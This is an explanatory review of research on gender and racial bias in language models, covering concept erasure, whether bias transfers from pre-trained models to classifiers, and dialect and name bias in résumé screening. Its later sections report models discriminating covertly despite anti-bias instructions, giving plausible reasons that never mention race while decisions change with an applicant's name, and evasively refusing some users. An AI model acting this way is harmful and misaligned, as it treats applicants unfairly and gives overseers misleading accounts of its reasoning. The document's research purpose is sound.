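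| | Gender recovered | Occupation correct | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. All three methods brought the accuracy of gender prediction close to that level and roughly halved the gap, but they also got about a third fewer occupations right. With 250 dimensions, LEOPARD still predicted occupations with 70.1% accuracy and had a gap of 0.106. This milder version also weakened the pattern behind De-Arteaga and colleagues' compounding theorem, with the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women falling from 0.84 to 0.13.

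The figures for recovered gender are probably too low, because Saillenfest and Lemberger tested with a fairly simple neural network. Akbari and colleagues used stronger classifiers on the same dataset and could predict gender about 8 points above chance even after applying the best of the older methods they tried, including FaRM and KRaM.

Their own method, Obliviator, trains a small network in rounds to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. The measure detects any smooth function of the representation that varies with gender, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Other terms in the objective reward the network for preserving the original information and, if the developer has occupation labels, information about occupation. On BERT's representations of the biographies, Obliviator cut the root mean square TPR gap from 0.157 to 0.046,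 the largest reduction of any method here. On representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, it cut the gap from 0.152 to 0.066.

Erasing gender with Obliviator lowers occupation accuracy substantially. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports occupation accuracy of about 56% when gender recovery has fallen to about 56%, or 61% if the method also uses occupation labels. That is roughly 19 to 24 points below the 80% that Saillenfest and Lemberger got without erasure, though the papers used somewhat different classifiers.

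A loss of accuracy that large may explain part of the reduction in the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it. A classifier that called everyone a professor, for example, would have no gap in any occupation and would still be right about 30% of the time. But if every TPR had fallen in proportion to accuracy, from 80% to 56%, the gap would have dropped only to about 0.11.

How much accuracy erasure loses also depends on how closely the attribute and the task are linked. Akbari et al. varied this link in a collection of tweets labelled happy or sad, from which they erased race, inferred from dialect. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing race recovery to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same degree of erasure lowered it from 72.4% to 57.8%.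 Akbari et al. attribute this to skewed samples, which give a poor estimate of the true dependence. The result from He et al. suggests a further reason that would remain even with better estimates, which is that dialect and sentiment overlap in the skewed data, so deleting one deletes part of the other.

#### A better trade-off

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues considerably reduced the amount of other information lost when gender is erased. In their method, an encoder network turns each representation into a code, and a decoder network rebuilds the original from the code plus the person's gender. Because the decoder gets gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training removes gender from the code by penalizing dependence between the two, and keeps the other information by rewarding accurate rebuilding.

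On BERT's representations, this method kept about 74% occupation accuracy with gender recovery at about 56%. That accuracy is 13 to 18 points higher than Obliviator's at the same level of gender recovery, and the method used no occupation labels. On DeepSeek's representations, it kept 76% occupation accuracy with gender recovery at 57%. The figures for both methods come from the best of five training runs, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results from a single run.

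Simai and colleagues also prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of gender, no other independent code can retain more information. The proof assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of gender. The researchers call this assumption idealised, and biographies don't satisfy it because occupation is associated with gender. In a simulation where they gradually increased the dependence, the code stayed free of the attribute and lost more of the information related to it, but kept almost all the unrelated information.

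### Why erasure doesn't guarantee fair decisions

If a representation is fully independent of gender, so is any label that a classifier computes from it. That guarantees demographic parity for every classifier and every task, but it does not guarantee equal true positive rates.

The invented hospital has 160 surgeons among 480 men and 40 among 520 women. Suppose a classifier lists 20% of each group, 96 men and 104 women, and all the listed men are surgeons. The TPR for men is then 60%, the highest possible for a list of that length. The 104 women could include all 40 female surgeons, for a TPR of 100%, or only 10 of them, for a TPR of 25%. Being on the list is independent of gender in either case. Full erasure therefore allows a gap of 40 points against men, a gap of 35 points against women, or no gap.

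Akbari and colleagues' figures for BERT illustrate the difference. Full independence would bring their measure of demographic parity to zero, but it fell only 28%, from 0.0204 to 0.0147. The TPR gap fell by 70%, although the theory doesn't guarantee any reduction in it. The parity measure is an average over 28 occupations, so the differences add up to 0.57 before erasure and 0.41 after. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, someone who knew only the predicted occupations could have guessed gender correctly 64% of the time before erasure and 60% after, compared with 50% under full independence. Either the erasure was incomplete when the researchers took these measurements, or it didn't fully carry over to the test data. The smaller TPR gap is a real improvement, but it is an experimental result on this dataset, and a developer can't count on it elsewhere.

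Equal true positive and false positive rates require predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true label. The within-diagnosis version of LEACE is designed for this, but it equalises only averages, and only on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues don't offer a nonlinear version.

### How far this answers "Lipstick on a Pig"

Erasure answers the technical part of the critique. Saillenfest and Lemberger ran a test much like Gonen and Goldberg's on about 22,000 GloVe vectors, again labelled by their original projections. A neural network distinguished male words from female ones with 100% accuracy before erasure and 51.8% after LEOPARD, where guessing gives 50%. The vectors also remained useful, as the correlation between their cosines and human ratings of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. A stronger classifier might recover more, but LEOPARD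 still removed much more gender information than hard debiasing, after which a classifier was 88.9% accurate.

Erasure is a weaker answer to the objection that words cluster for legitimate reasons. An eraser can't distinguish "nurse", which leans female because of a stereotype, from "breastfeeding", which leans female because of its meaning. It removes whatever predicts the attribute, which in biographies includes real information about people's work.

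Gonen and Goldberg worried more that a program might learn from an employer's past decisions to favor men. If the program received only representations from which gender had been fully erased, it could not select men at a higher rate than women. But it could still reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection.

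Fine-tuning the whole model on the original biographies brings gender back in, because the model can extract it from the text again. Erasure therefore suits systems that compute a representation once and train a small classifier on top. A large language model that answers a prompt has no single point where a developer could intervene. *LEACE* includes a procedure that erases an attribute at every layer of a network in turn, and researchers have since tried editing the internal activations of models that screen job applicants.

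## Whether a model's bias carries over to classifiers built on it

A company that releases a language model would like to debias it once and have every classifier built on it come out fairer. That works only if the classifiers get their bias from the model, an idea Steed and colleagues named the bias transfer hypothesis. In its strong form, a classifier's bias comes mostly from the pre-trained model. This form is false for a given task if a large change in the pre-trained model's bias leaves the classifier's decisions as unequal as before. In the weak form, the pre-trained model's bias makes some difference to the decisions. One failed attempt at debiasing doesn't refute the weak form, since the method may have removed the wrong thing. Refuting it would take several well-aimed interventions on different tasks, all without effect.

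Many studies test whether upstream and downstream bias scores rise and fall together, rather than whether bias transfers. The scores can do so without any transfer. For example, most surgeons are men in both the web pages used for pre-training and the biographies used for fine-tuning, so a model could learn this pattern separately from each.

### Raising and lowering the bias of word vectors

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* describes hundreds of models trained on word vectors with deliberately lowered or raised bias. One method drops sentences from the text used to train the vectors. Dropping "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, and dropping the same sentence with "he" raises it. The other method, Attract-Repel, adjusts finished vectors. It lowers the bias by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or raises it by doing the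 reverse.

After each change, the researchers measured upstream bias with WEAT, the word association test. They then trained a model on the fixed vectors and measured the model's gaps in true positive rate (TPR) and precision. The tasks were working out whom an English pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They used two kinds of word vectors, word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling.

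No correlation held across these conditions. For pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps when the embeddings came from word2vec, but none when they came from fastText. In English hate speech detection, a higher WEAT score went with a larger TPR gap when the researchers used Attract-Repel, but with a smaller gap when they dropped sentences. In Spanish, they found no positive correlation for gender under any condition. They found a positive correlation for migrants but attributed it to noise.

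One would most expect a link in the pronoun task, because WEAT and the pronoun test both use words for careers. Moving "she" closer to "CEO" directly helps a program connect the two. The Spanish results deserve less weight because there were fewer data points and the researchers had to rewrite the test. Almost all the nouns for both science and art in the existing translation were grammatically feminine, which distorts the cosines.

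These results are a good reason not to use WEAT to predict a classifier's bias. They are weaker evidence about whether word vectors pass their bias on to classifiers, because a lack of correlation can also mean that WEAT measures the wrong thing.

### Debiasing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues changed the model itself and then fine-tuned it. Their biographies had no pronouns, so any gap had to come from other words. One of their interventions was SentDebias, which finds the directions $v_j$ that carry gender and subtracts each representation's component along them:

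$$\hat h=h-\gamma\sum_j\langle h,v_j\rangle\,v_j$$

Setting γ = 1 removes the component, much as hard debiasing does. The most extreme setting, γ = 50, reverses the component's direction and makes it 49 times its original size. The researchers also added random noise to RoBERTa's word vectors, and fine-tuned a copy of the network that had not been pre-trained.

The table gives the correlation, across the 28 occupations, between the bias before and after each intervention.

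| Intervention | Upstream bias | Downstream bias |
|---|---|---|
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| No pre-training | −0.08 | 0.93 |

The correlation of 0.96 isn't decisive, because a correlation ignores size and would be 1 even if every gap had halved. The upstream pattern also persisted, with a correlation of 0.87, even though the pronoun scores had fallen. The sizes of the downstream gaps are better evidence. They hardly changed at any level of debiasing, and the classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

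The network without pre-training is even stronger evidence. Its upstream bias had nothing in common with RoBERTa's, yet after fine-tuning it had nearly the same pattern of gaps, which it can only have learned from the biographies. The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore wrong for this task.

The results for the toxicity classifier were less clear. Steed and colleagues measured its downstream bias by the false positive rate for comments that mention a group. (Their printed formula gives the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses, but their text describes harmless comments that it flags, so the formula is probably a mistake.) Adding noise or skipping pre-training lowered the median bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", persisted or grew. Skipping pre-training also cut accuracy from 94% to 67%, which makes that classifier hard to compare with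 the others.

#### What predicts the gaps

Before any intervention, upstream and downstream bias did correlate, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. To find out why, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

$$\log\frac{\text{TPR}_{she}}{\text{TPR}_{he}}=\beta_0+\beta_1U+\beta_2\pi+f+c$$

*U* is the upstream pronoun score for an occupation, and π is the share of its biographies in the fine-tuning data that use "she". The terms *f* and *c* account for differences between test sentences and between versions of the model.

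Across all the pre-trained versions, β₂ was 0.633 and β₁ was −0.018. If women's share of an occupation is 10 percentage points higher, the ratio of women's TPR to men's is $e^{0.0633}$ times as large, or 6.5% higher. Lowering the upstream score by 0.3, as debiasing did for nurses, is associated with an increase of only 0.5% in that ratio. In the unaltered model, the upstream score explained 3% of the variation in downstream bias. Adding women's share to the regression raised the explained variation to 50% and turned β₁ from slightly positive to slightly negative. The original correlation therefore seems to come from the gender make-up of the occupations, which is reflected in both bodies of text.

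For comments, upstream bias still had some predictive power. The FPR for a group was 3.7% higher when RoBERTa's completions for that group were one standard deviation more negative, and 6.3% higher when the share of the group's mentions that were toxic was 10 points higher. This gives some support to the weak form, though a regression can't rule out another common cause.

### Changing the fine-tuning data

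Women's share of an occupation predicts the gap, but a developer can't control the gap by changing that share. Steed and colleagues removed biographies of the more common gender until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he". The gaps stayed about as large, and the downstream pattern still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling changes the number of biographies of each gender but not their wording.

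They also removed comments that mention identity terms, in some runs only the toxic ones and in others all of them. These are the correlations between the resulting pattern of false positives and the original one:

| Comments removed | RoBERTa | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic mentions | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All mentions | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The study's best evidence for bias transfer comes from fine-tuning RoBERTa on data with no comments containing "gay", although its title is an argument against relying on upstream debiasing. The model still ended up with almost the same biases, so they must have come from pre-training. Without pre-training the biases disappeared, but a small number of mentions in the fine-tuning data was enough to bring them back.

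For comments, pre-training and fine-tuning can each produce the bias on their own. Someone who removes it from only the model or only the data will therefore blame the other. When the fine-tuning data contain the same bias, an upstream intervention with no visible effect is little evidence against the weak form of the hypothesis.

### Ranking models by their upstream scores

A developer choosing between models needs to know whether the one with the lower bias score will make the fairer classifier. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) tested this on 28 models: seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the similar ALBERT, and three debiased copies of each version. They ranked the models by three upstream scores, based on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and by the average TPR gap on the biographies.

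They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the biographies, τ was −0.02, −0.17 and −0.20. At −0.20, a developer who always picked the model with the better upstream score would have got the fairer classifier in only 40% of pairs, compared with 50% by choosing at random. The highest of the nine values, 0.53, was for a test of whether a model rates sentences about a profession as closer in meaning to sentences about men or about women.

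All three debiasing methods improved the upstream scores, but they tended to increase the TPR gap for the biographies. Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias every 500 steps during fine-tuning and found that it rose in both the original and debiased models. They conclude that the models relearn bias from the task's data. But part of the rise would happen anyway, because a classifier that can't yet recognise any occupation has no TPR gap and can only acquire one by learning the task.

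Cao and colleagues did a similar comparison with 19 models, including the text generators GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. They fine-tuned the models to detect toxicity or hate speech, then correlated how much the false positive rates varied across groups with how much two upstream scores did. They calculated 12 correlations, covering gender, race and religion, and only one was above 0.3.

The later audit found that most of the sentences in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are flawed, so a weak correlation with their scores is not surprising. The result is still useful because developers use these scores to choose models.

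### Debiasing that lasted

Some interventions on a model survive fine-tuning. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa twice. First they trained it to detect hate speech, with a penalty whenever deleting an identity term changed its prediction. Then they replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on other data without any penalty.

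They used posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They tested the final classifier on template sentences like those of Dixon and colleagues and scored it with the same sum of FPR gaps, where lower is better.

| First round | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Without the penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
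| With the penalty | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| None, but penalty in the final training | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The penalty clearly helped when both rounds used Gab. When the data changed between rounds, most of the improvement came from having a first round at all, and the penalty's extra benefit was no larger than the variation between runs. Penalising the final classifier directly worked much better in every case.

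For dialect, the final classifier flagged fewer tweets in African-American English after a first round of training that used an adversary to reduce bias. The share flagged fell from 21.2% to 18.8%, compared with 21.0% after an ordinary first round. For pronouns, the gap on WinoBias grew from 8.0 points to 10.5 after an ordinary first round on the biographies, and to 9.3 after a debiased one. Trying to remove several biases in one model gave unstable results.

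Kaneko and colleagues object that Jin and colleagues tested only one model and two datasets on gender stereotypes. The objection is fair for gender, but Jin and colleagues also used four datasets on identity terms and dialect, where the results were better. They also claim only that the effect partly persists.

SentDebias removes a gender direction from a general-purpose model without reference to any task. Jin and colleagues instead trained the model to ignore identity terms when detecting hate speech, then tested whether it still ignored them after a second round of training on the same task. This difference may matter. They found that the first round had made the model's reliance on these terms small and slow to change at the start of the second. Freezing the model in the second round, which ought to preserve the effect best, helped when the model moved from one hate speech collection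 to the other but hurt in the reverse direction.

*The Birth of Bias* (2022) offers causal evidence from an LSTM, an older type of language model. Changing the bias in the LSTM's input word vectors changed its downstream bias.

In the most relevant recent test, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 on questions like "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer and raises that of the other. It also penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities, so that the model doesn't swap one stereotype for its opposite. A fourth term in the training objective keeps the model's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the original.

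They then either fine-tuned each model as a classifier or used it to produce representations for a separate classifier. The tasks were predicting credit risk, employment and income. Downstream fairness improved in most settings with no significant loss of accuracy. The researchers selected the final versions by accuracy alone, not by fairness. This supports the weak form for models larger and newer than RoBERTa. The result may not carry over to biographies or comments, because the stereotypes they removed were about money and work, like the decisions they tested, and the data were tables of personal records.

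### A better upstream measure

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) suspected that the usual upstream scores were at fault. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on original and debiased versions of the biographies, then measured how easily a classifier could extract gender from the model's representations. Their measure, compression, is higher when the classifier predicts gender well after few examples. They compared it with CEAT, a version of WEAT for models whose word vectors depend on the sentence.

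Downstream bias in this table is the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women. For the last column, Orgad and colleagues froze the fine-tuned model and retrained only its output layer on the original biographies.

| Fine-tuning data | Compression | CEAT | Downstream bias | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
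| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing biographies from the training data greatly reduced the measured bias, but most of it returned when the output layer was replaced. The representations had kept the gender information, and only the last layer had learned not to use it. This extends Gonen and Goldberg's finding to debiasing through the training data. It matters to anyone who adapts a debiased classifier to another task. Compression partly indicated that the bias would return, while CEAT was nearly the same for three of the four models.

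For the biographies classifier, compression accounted for 45% of the variation in the total TPR gap after retraining, and CEAT for 4%. Before retraining, the figures were 5% and 2%, so compression was a poor predictor of the gap in the classifier that someone would actually use. On a pronoun task, the figures before retraining were 82% for compression and 30% for CEAT.

However, Orgad and colleagues took both measurements after fine-tuning, and they measured compression on the same texts as the downstream gaps. A developer therefore can't use their result directly to predict whether a general-purpose model will make a fair classifier.

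Their success with balancing also seems to contradict Steed and colleagues, who removed biographies from the same dataset to little effect. The results probably differ because Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns. Balancing can stop a model from treating "she" as evidence against "surgeon", but it does less about subtler differences in wording.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

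A prompted model has no fine-tuning data for the task that could overwrite its bias. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on WinoBias. The upstream test recorded which of the two occupations in a sentence the model gave the higher probability of being the pronoun's referent. The downstream test posed the same question in multiple-choice form. In both tests, the bias for an occupation was how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male, minus how often it chose it when the pronoun was female.

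For each model, the correlation between the two across 40 occupations was at least 0.94. It was at least 0.97 when Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step before answering, and at least 0.90 when the prompt included 20 to 100 solved examples, even when those examples contradicted the stereotypes. A different set of questions, covering other attributes, gave correlations from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socio-economic status.

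The size of the bias varied much more. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers switched to multiple choice, although the correlation was 0.94. A prompt can thus halve a model's bias and still count as full "transfer". A prompt can also turn the correlation negative. When the prompt stated that all people in stereotypically female occupations were men and all people in stereotypically male occupations were women, Llama 3 8B's correlation went from 0.98 to −0.62. Its average bias was still 18%, compared with 28% before, so much of the bias had reversed direction.

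WinoBias uses occupations with a strong stereotype in either direction, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose half of them average +30 points upstream and +10 downstream, and the other half average −30 and −10. Within each half, the scores have standard deviations of 15 upstream and 5 downstream but are uncorrelated. The overall correlation is still 0.8, because the upstream and downstream averages have the same sign in each half. The observed correlation of 0.94 is higher, so the models probably also preserve some of the ranking within each half.

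### Why the results disagree

The headline numbers seem to conflict, but the studies compared different things.

| Study | Compared | Use of the model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* | Altered word vectors | Fixed vectors | Inconsistent |
| Kaneko and colleagues | 28 models | Fine-tuning | −0.20 to 0.53 (τ) |
| Cao and colleagues | 19 models | Fine-tuning | −0.38 to 0.73 |
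| Steed and colleagues | Occupations or identity terms in one model | Fine-tuning | 0.43 and 0.59 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Occupations in one model | Prompting | 0.94 or more |

Much of the contrast between these results corresponds to differences in the "Compared" column. Even if a model's bias follows the same pattern across occupations, such as nurse and surgeon, before and after a classifier is built on it, the more biased of two models may not produce the more biased classifier. Every model in a collection could have a correlation of 0.94 across occupations while the ranking of the models by average bias changed completely. The Apple results therefore don't justify using upstream scores to choose between models.

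Prompting probably preserves more of a model's bias than fine-tuning, since it doesn't change the weights. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues also had models continue passages of text without fine-tuning them first, and the correlations with upstream scores ranged from −0.58 to 0.67.

Using the same measure throughout seems to matter more. Sivakumar and colleagues applied the same formula to the same sentences both times, so their correlation comes close to testing whether a model answers the same question consistently in two formats. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in an upstream test with toxic and non-toxic ones, the test's correlations with the bias of the toxicity and hate speech classifiers rose in all six cases. The highest was only 0.49, however, so mismatched measures explain only part of the problem.

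The type of model is a weaker explanation. Sivakumar and colleagues stress that earlier work mostly used models like BERT, which fill in blanks, whereas theirs predict the next word. But Cao and colleagues included GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which also predict the next word, and still didn't find strong correlations. Size could still play a part, since the largest GPT-Neo they tested had 2.7 billion parameters.

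Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, attribute the failure to find a consistent link between a model's bias and its classifiers' bias to the test data. They fine-tuned three models to detect toxic comments and built a balanced test set by swapping identity words, so that each group appeared in the same comments. On this set, CrowS-Pairs scores correlated positively with the gaps between groups for every model, while on the original comments there was no consistent relation. But SEAT, another upstream score, correlated negatively on the balanced set, and StereoSet's correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative. With three models and three attributes, each correlation seems to rest on only three points, and three unrelated points give a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, about half the time. The experiment therefore can't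 show that better test data reveal a hidden link, though such data are still worth having. SentDebias mostly failed to improve fairness when Elsafoury and colleagues applied it, as Steed and colleagues had also found.

The correlations do not show what would happen if a developer made a model less biased, and Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Yet they recommend building fairer pre-trained models as the most direct way to reduce bias after prompting, which assumes that the pre-trained model's bias causes the later bias. This is plausible because the same weights produce both the upstream and downstream answers. But SentDebias changed RoBERTa's pronoun scores without changing what the classifier did, so reducing bias upstream could fail to reduce it downstream. A direct test would be to retrain a large model as Arzaghi and colleagues did, prompt it to classify texts about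 people, and compare its decisions with those of the original.

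## Language models that pass simple bias tests and fail realistic ones

An employer who uses a language model to screen job applicants can tell it not to discriminate, then test it by sending the same résumé under different names. Many models pass this test but can still treat groups differently when the prompt describes a real company, or when something other than a name indicates the applicant's group.

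A model shows overt bias when it responds differently to a group that the text names, as in "a Black applicant". It shows covert bias when it responds differently to signals of the group, such as a dialect, a first name or a college. A model can have either kind without the other, so a test for overt bias may miss covert bias completely.

### The same words in two dialects

Sociolinguists study attitudes to speech with the matched-guise method, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the method for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African-American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One version might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They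 put each version into prompts such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability of next words such as "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race.

If $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the prompts with the two versions of tweet *i*, the association of a word *x* with African-American English is

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid a_i)}{P(x\mid s_i)}$$

A positive value means the dialect makes the word more likely. Hofmann and colleagues also ran the tests on unpaired tweets, which are more natural but can differ in topic. The results were similar, so they combined them.

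The tests covered twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4, all long out of date. Across 84 occupations, the average association with African-American English was −0.046, which means a job was on average roughly 4% to 5% less likely to follow a tweet in that dialect than one in standard American English. The jobs least associated with the dialect included professor, psychologist and economist, and the most associated included cook, soldier and guard.

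In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose "convicted" over "acquitted" in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African-American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African-American English and 22.8% with standard English. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's choice between two outcomes, but they don't predict real sentences, because no court decides cases this way. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, explained the results, and found that neither did.

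#### What human feedback changed

Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to stop it from producing offensive ones. To see how this affects bias, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor, GPT-3.5. They found the five adjectives each model linked most strongly with African Americans when prompts named the group, and the five when prompts used only the dialect. The table gives the adjectives' average favourability, as rated by crowdworkers, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

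| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Group named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

GPT-3.5's top adjectives included "brilliant" and "passionate" when the prompt named African Americans, but "lazy" and "aggressive" when it contained only the dialect. The overt results had improved greatly, while the small change in the covert results could easily have been due to chance.

Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. Their comparison doesn't establish this. It covers only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which may differ in other ways, and the increase between them was not statistically significant. They have clearer evidence that larger models showed more covert prejudice, even though those models understood African-American English better and showed less overt prejudice.

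#### Dialect bias in newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, standard English got better ratings on nearly every trait, mostly by small or moderate margins. When the prompt contained both versions of a tweet, DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by 52% on average. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

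The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to rate both versions of a tweet the same, using tweets it had rated separately. When they showed it the two versions side by side again, the gap had narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. A developer who tested only separate ratings would have missed these changes.

The size of such effects is hard to interpret. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models with adjectives that might matter to a landlord, neighbour or roommate. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after a statement in African-American English than after the same statement in standard English. But replacing the dialect with a trivial difference, such as liking red or blue, shifted the probabilities only modestly less. The probabilities of opposite adjectives also rose together. For example,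 Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which isn't a coherent stereotype. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since all ten models linked African-American English with negative adjectives for roommates. The study measured only the probabilities of words, not decisions about tenants.

Models also don't always treat a group better when the prompt names it. In the tests by Haq and Saldías, models refused users who said they were Black more often than users who wrote in African-American English. Almost all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Covert dialect bias persists in newer models than those Hofmann and colleagues tested, but the contrast they found between overt and covert bias depends on the model and the task.

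### Company details and the return of bias

Few applicants write résumés in dialect, but almost all include their names. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whether to interview the people described in 111 real IT résumés, varying the names and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to several paragraphs on fairness, and the main results average over all four.

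With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work. The gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was close to zero for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at most about 2 percentage points for four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real prompt might contain, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gaps for the three commercial models grew to between 6 and 9 points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11.

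The gap in the commercial models disappeared when the models had to give brief reasons before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points, or 15 with certain anti-bias instructions. They always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

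Part of the increase may come from lower acceptance rates. In the simple test, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, so few were close enough to the threshold for a name to decide the outcome. In the realistic test, Mistral accepted only 40%. If its assessments of candidates follow a bell curve, a bias that produces a 2-point gap at 87% acceptance would produce a gap of just under 4 points at 40%. The actual gap was 11 points, so the company details must have done more than lower Mistral's acceptance rate.

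To check whether diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, Karvonen and Marks deleted it from their prompts. The commercial models' gaps stayed about the same size, and gaps also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. They don't identify the cause. Their prompts were not fully realistic, because most contained no detailed job description. A model with little information about what the job required might give more weight to other things.

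#### Reasons that don't mention race

An employer may not catch such bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasons for references to race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering. In 63 résumés for which it changed its decision when the name changed, they found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning.

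In one case, Claude evaluated the same résumé, for an IT specialist with a military background, under two names. Under the name Tamika Williams, it called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it counted the military and government experience against the candidate and rejected him. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who read only that one. Seeing the bias requires comparing the two, but in real hiring each résumé is evaluated under only one name.

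#### College names

Deleting names from résumés did not remove all signs of race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included details about Meta, the open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

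A college's name can also suggest its prestige or academic strengths, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks found better evidence when they used examples unrelated to colleges to remove information about race from inside the models. The gap then shrank to a low level.

### Editing the model's activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Karvonen and Marks changed these activations while the model was reading the résumé. They worked out the changes from short invented scenarios, published by Tamkin and colleagues in 2023, about decisions such as hiring and lending. The method has four steps for each layer.

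1. Average the activations for each of two groups, such as scenarios about Black people and scenarios about white people. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by that number's standard deviation σ, and rescale to length 1. This gives a direction *u* for race.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

$$b=\tfrac12\,(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u)$$

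4. Whenever the model runs, move every activation *v* to the midpoint:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

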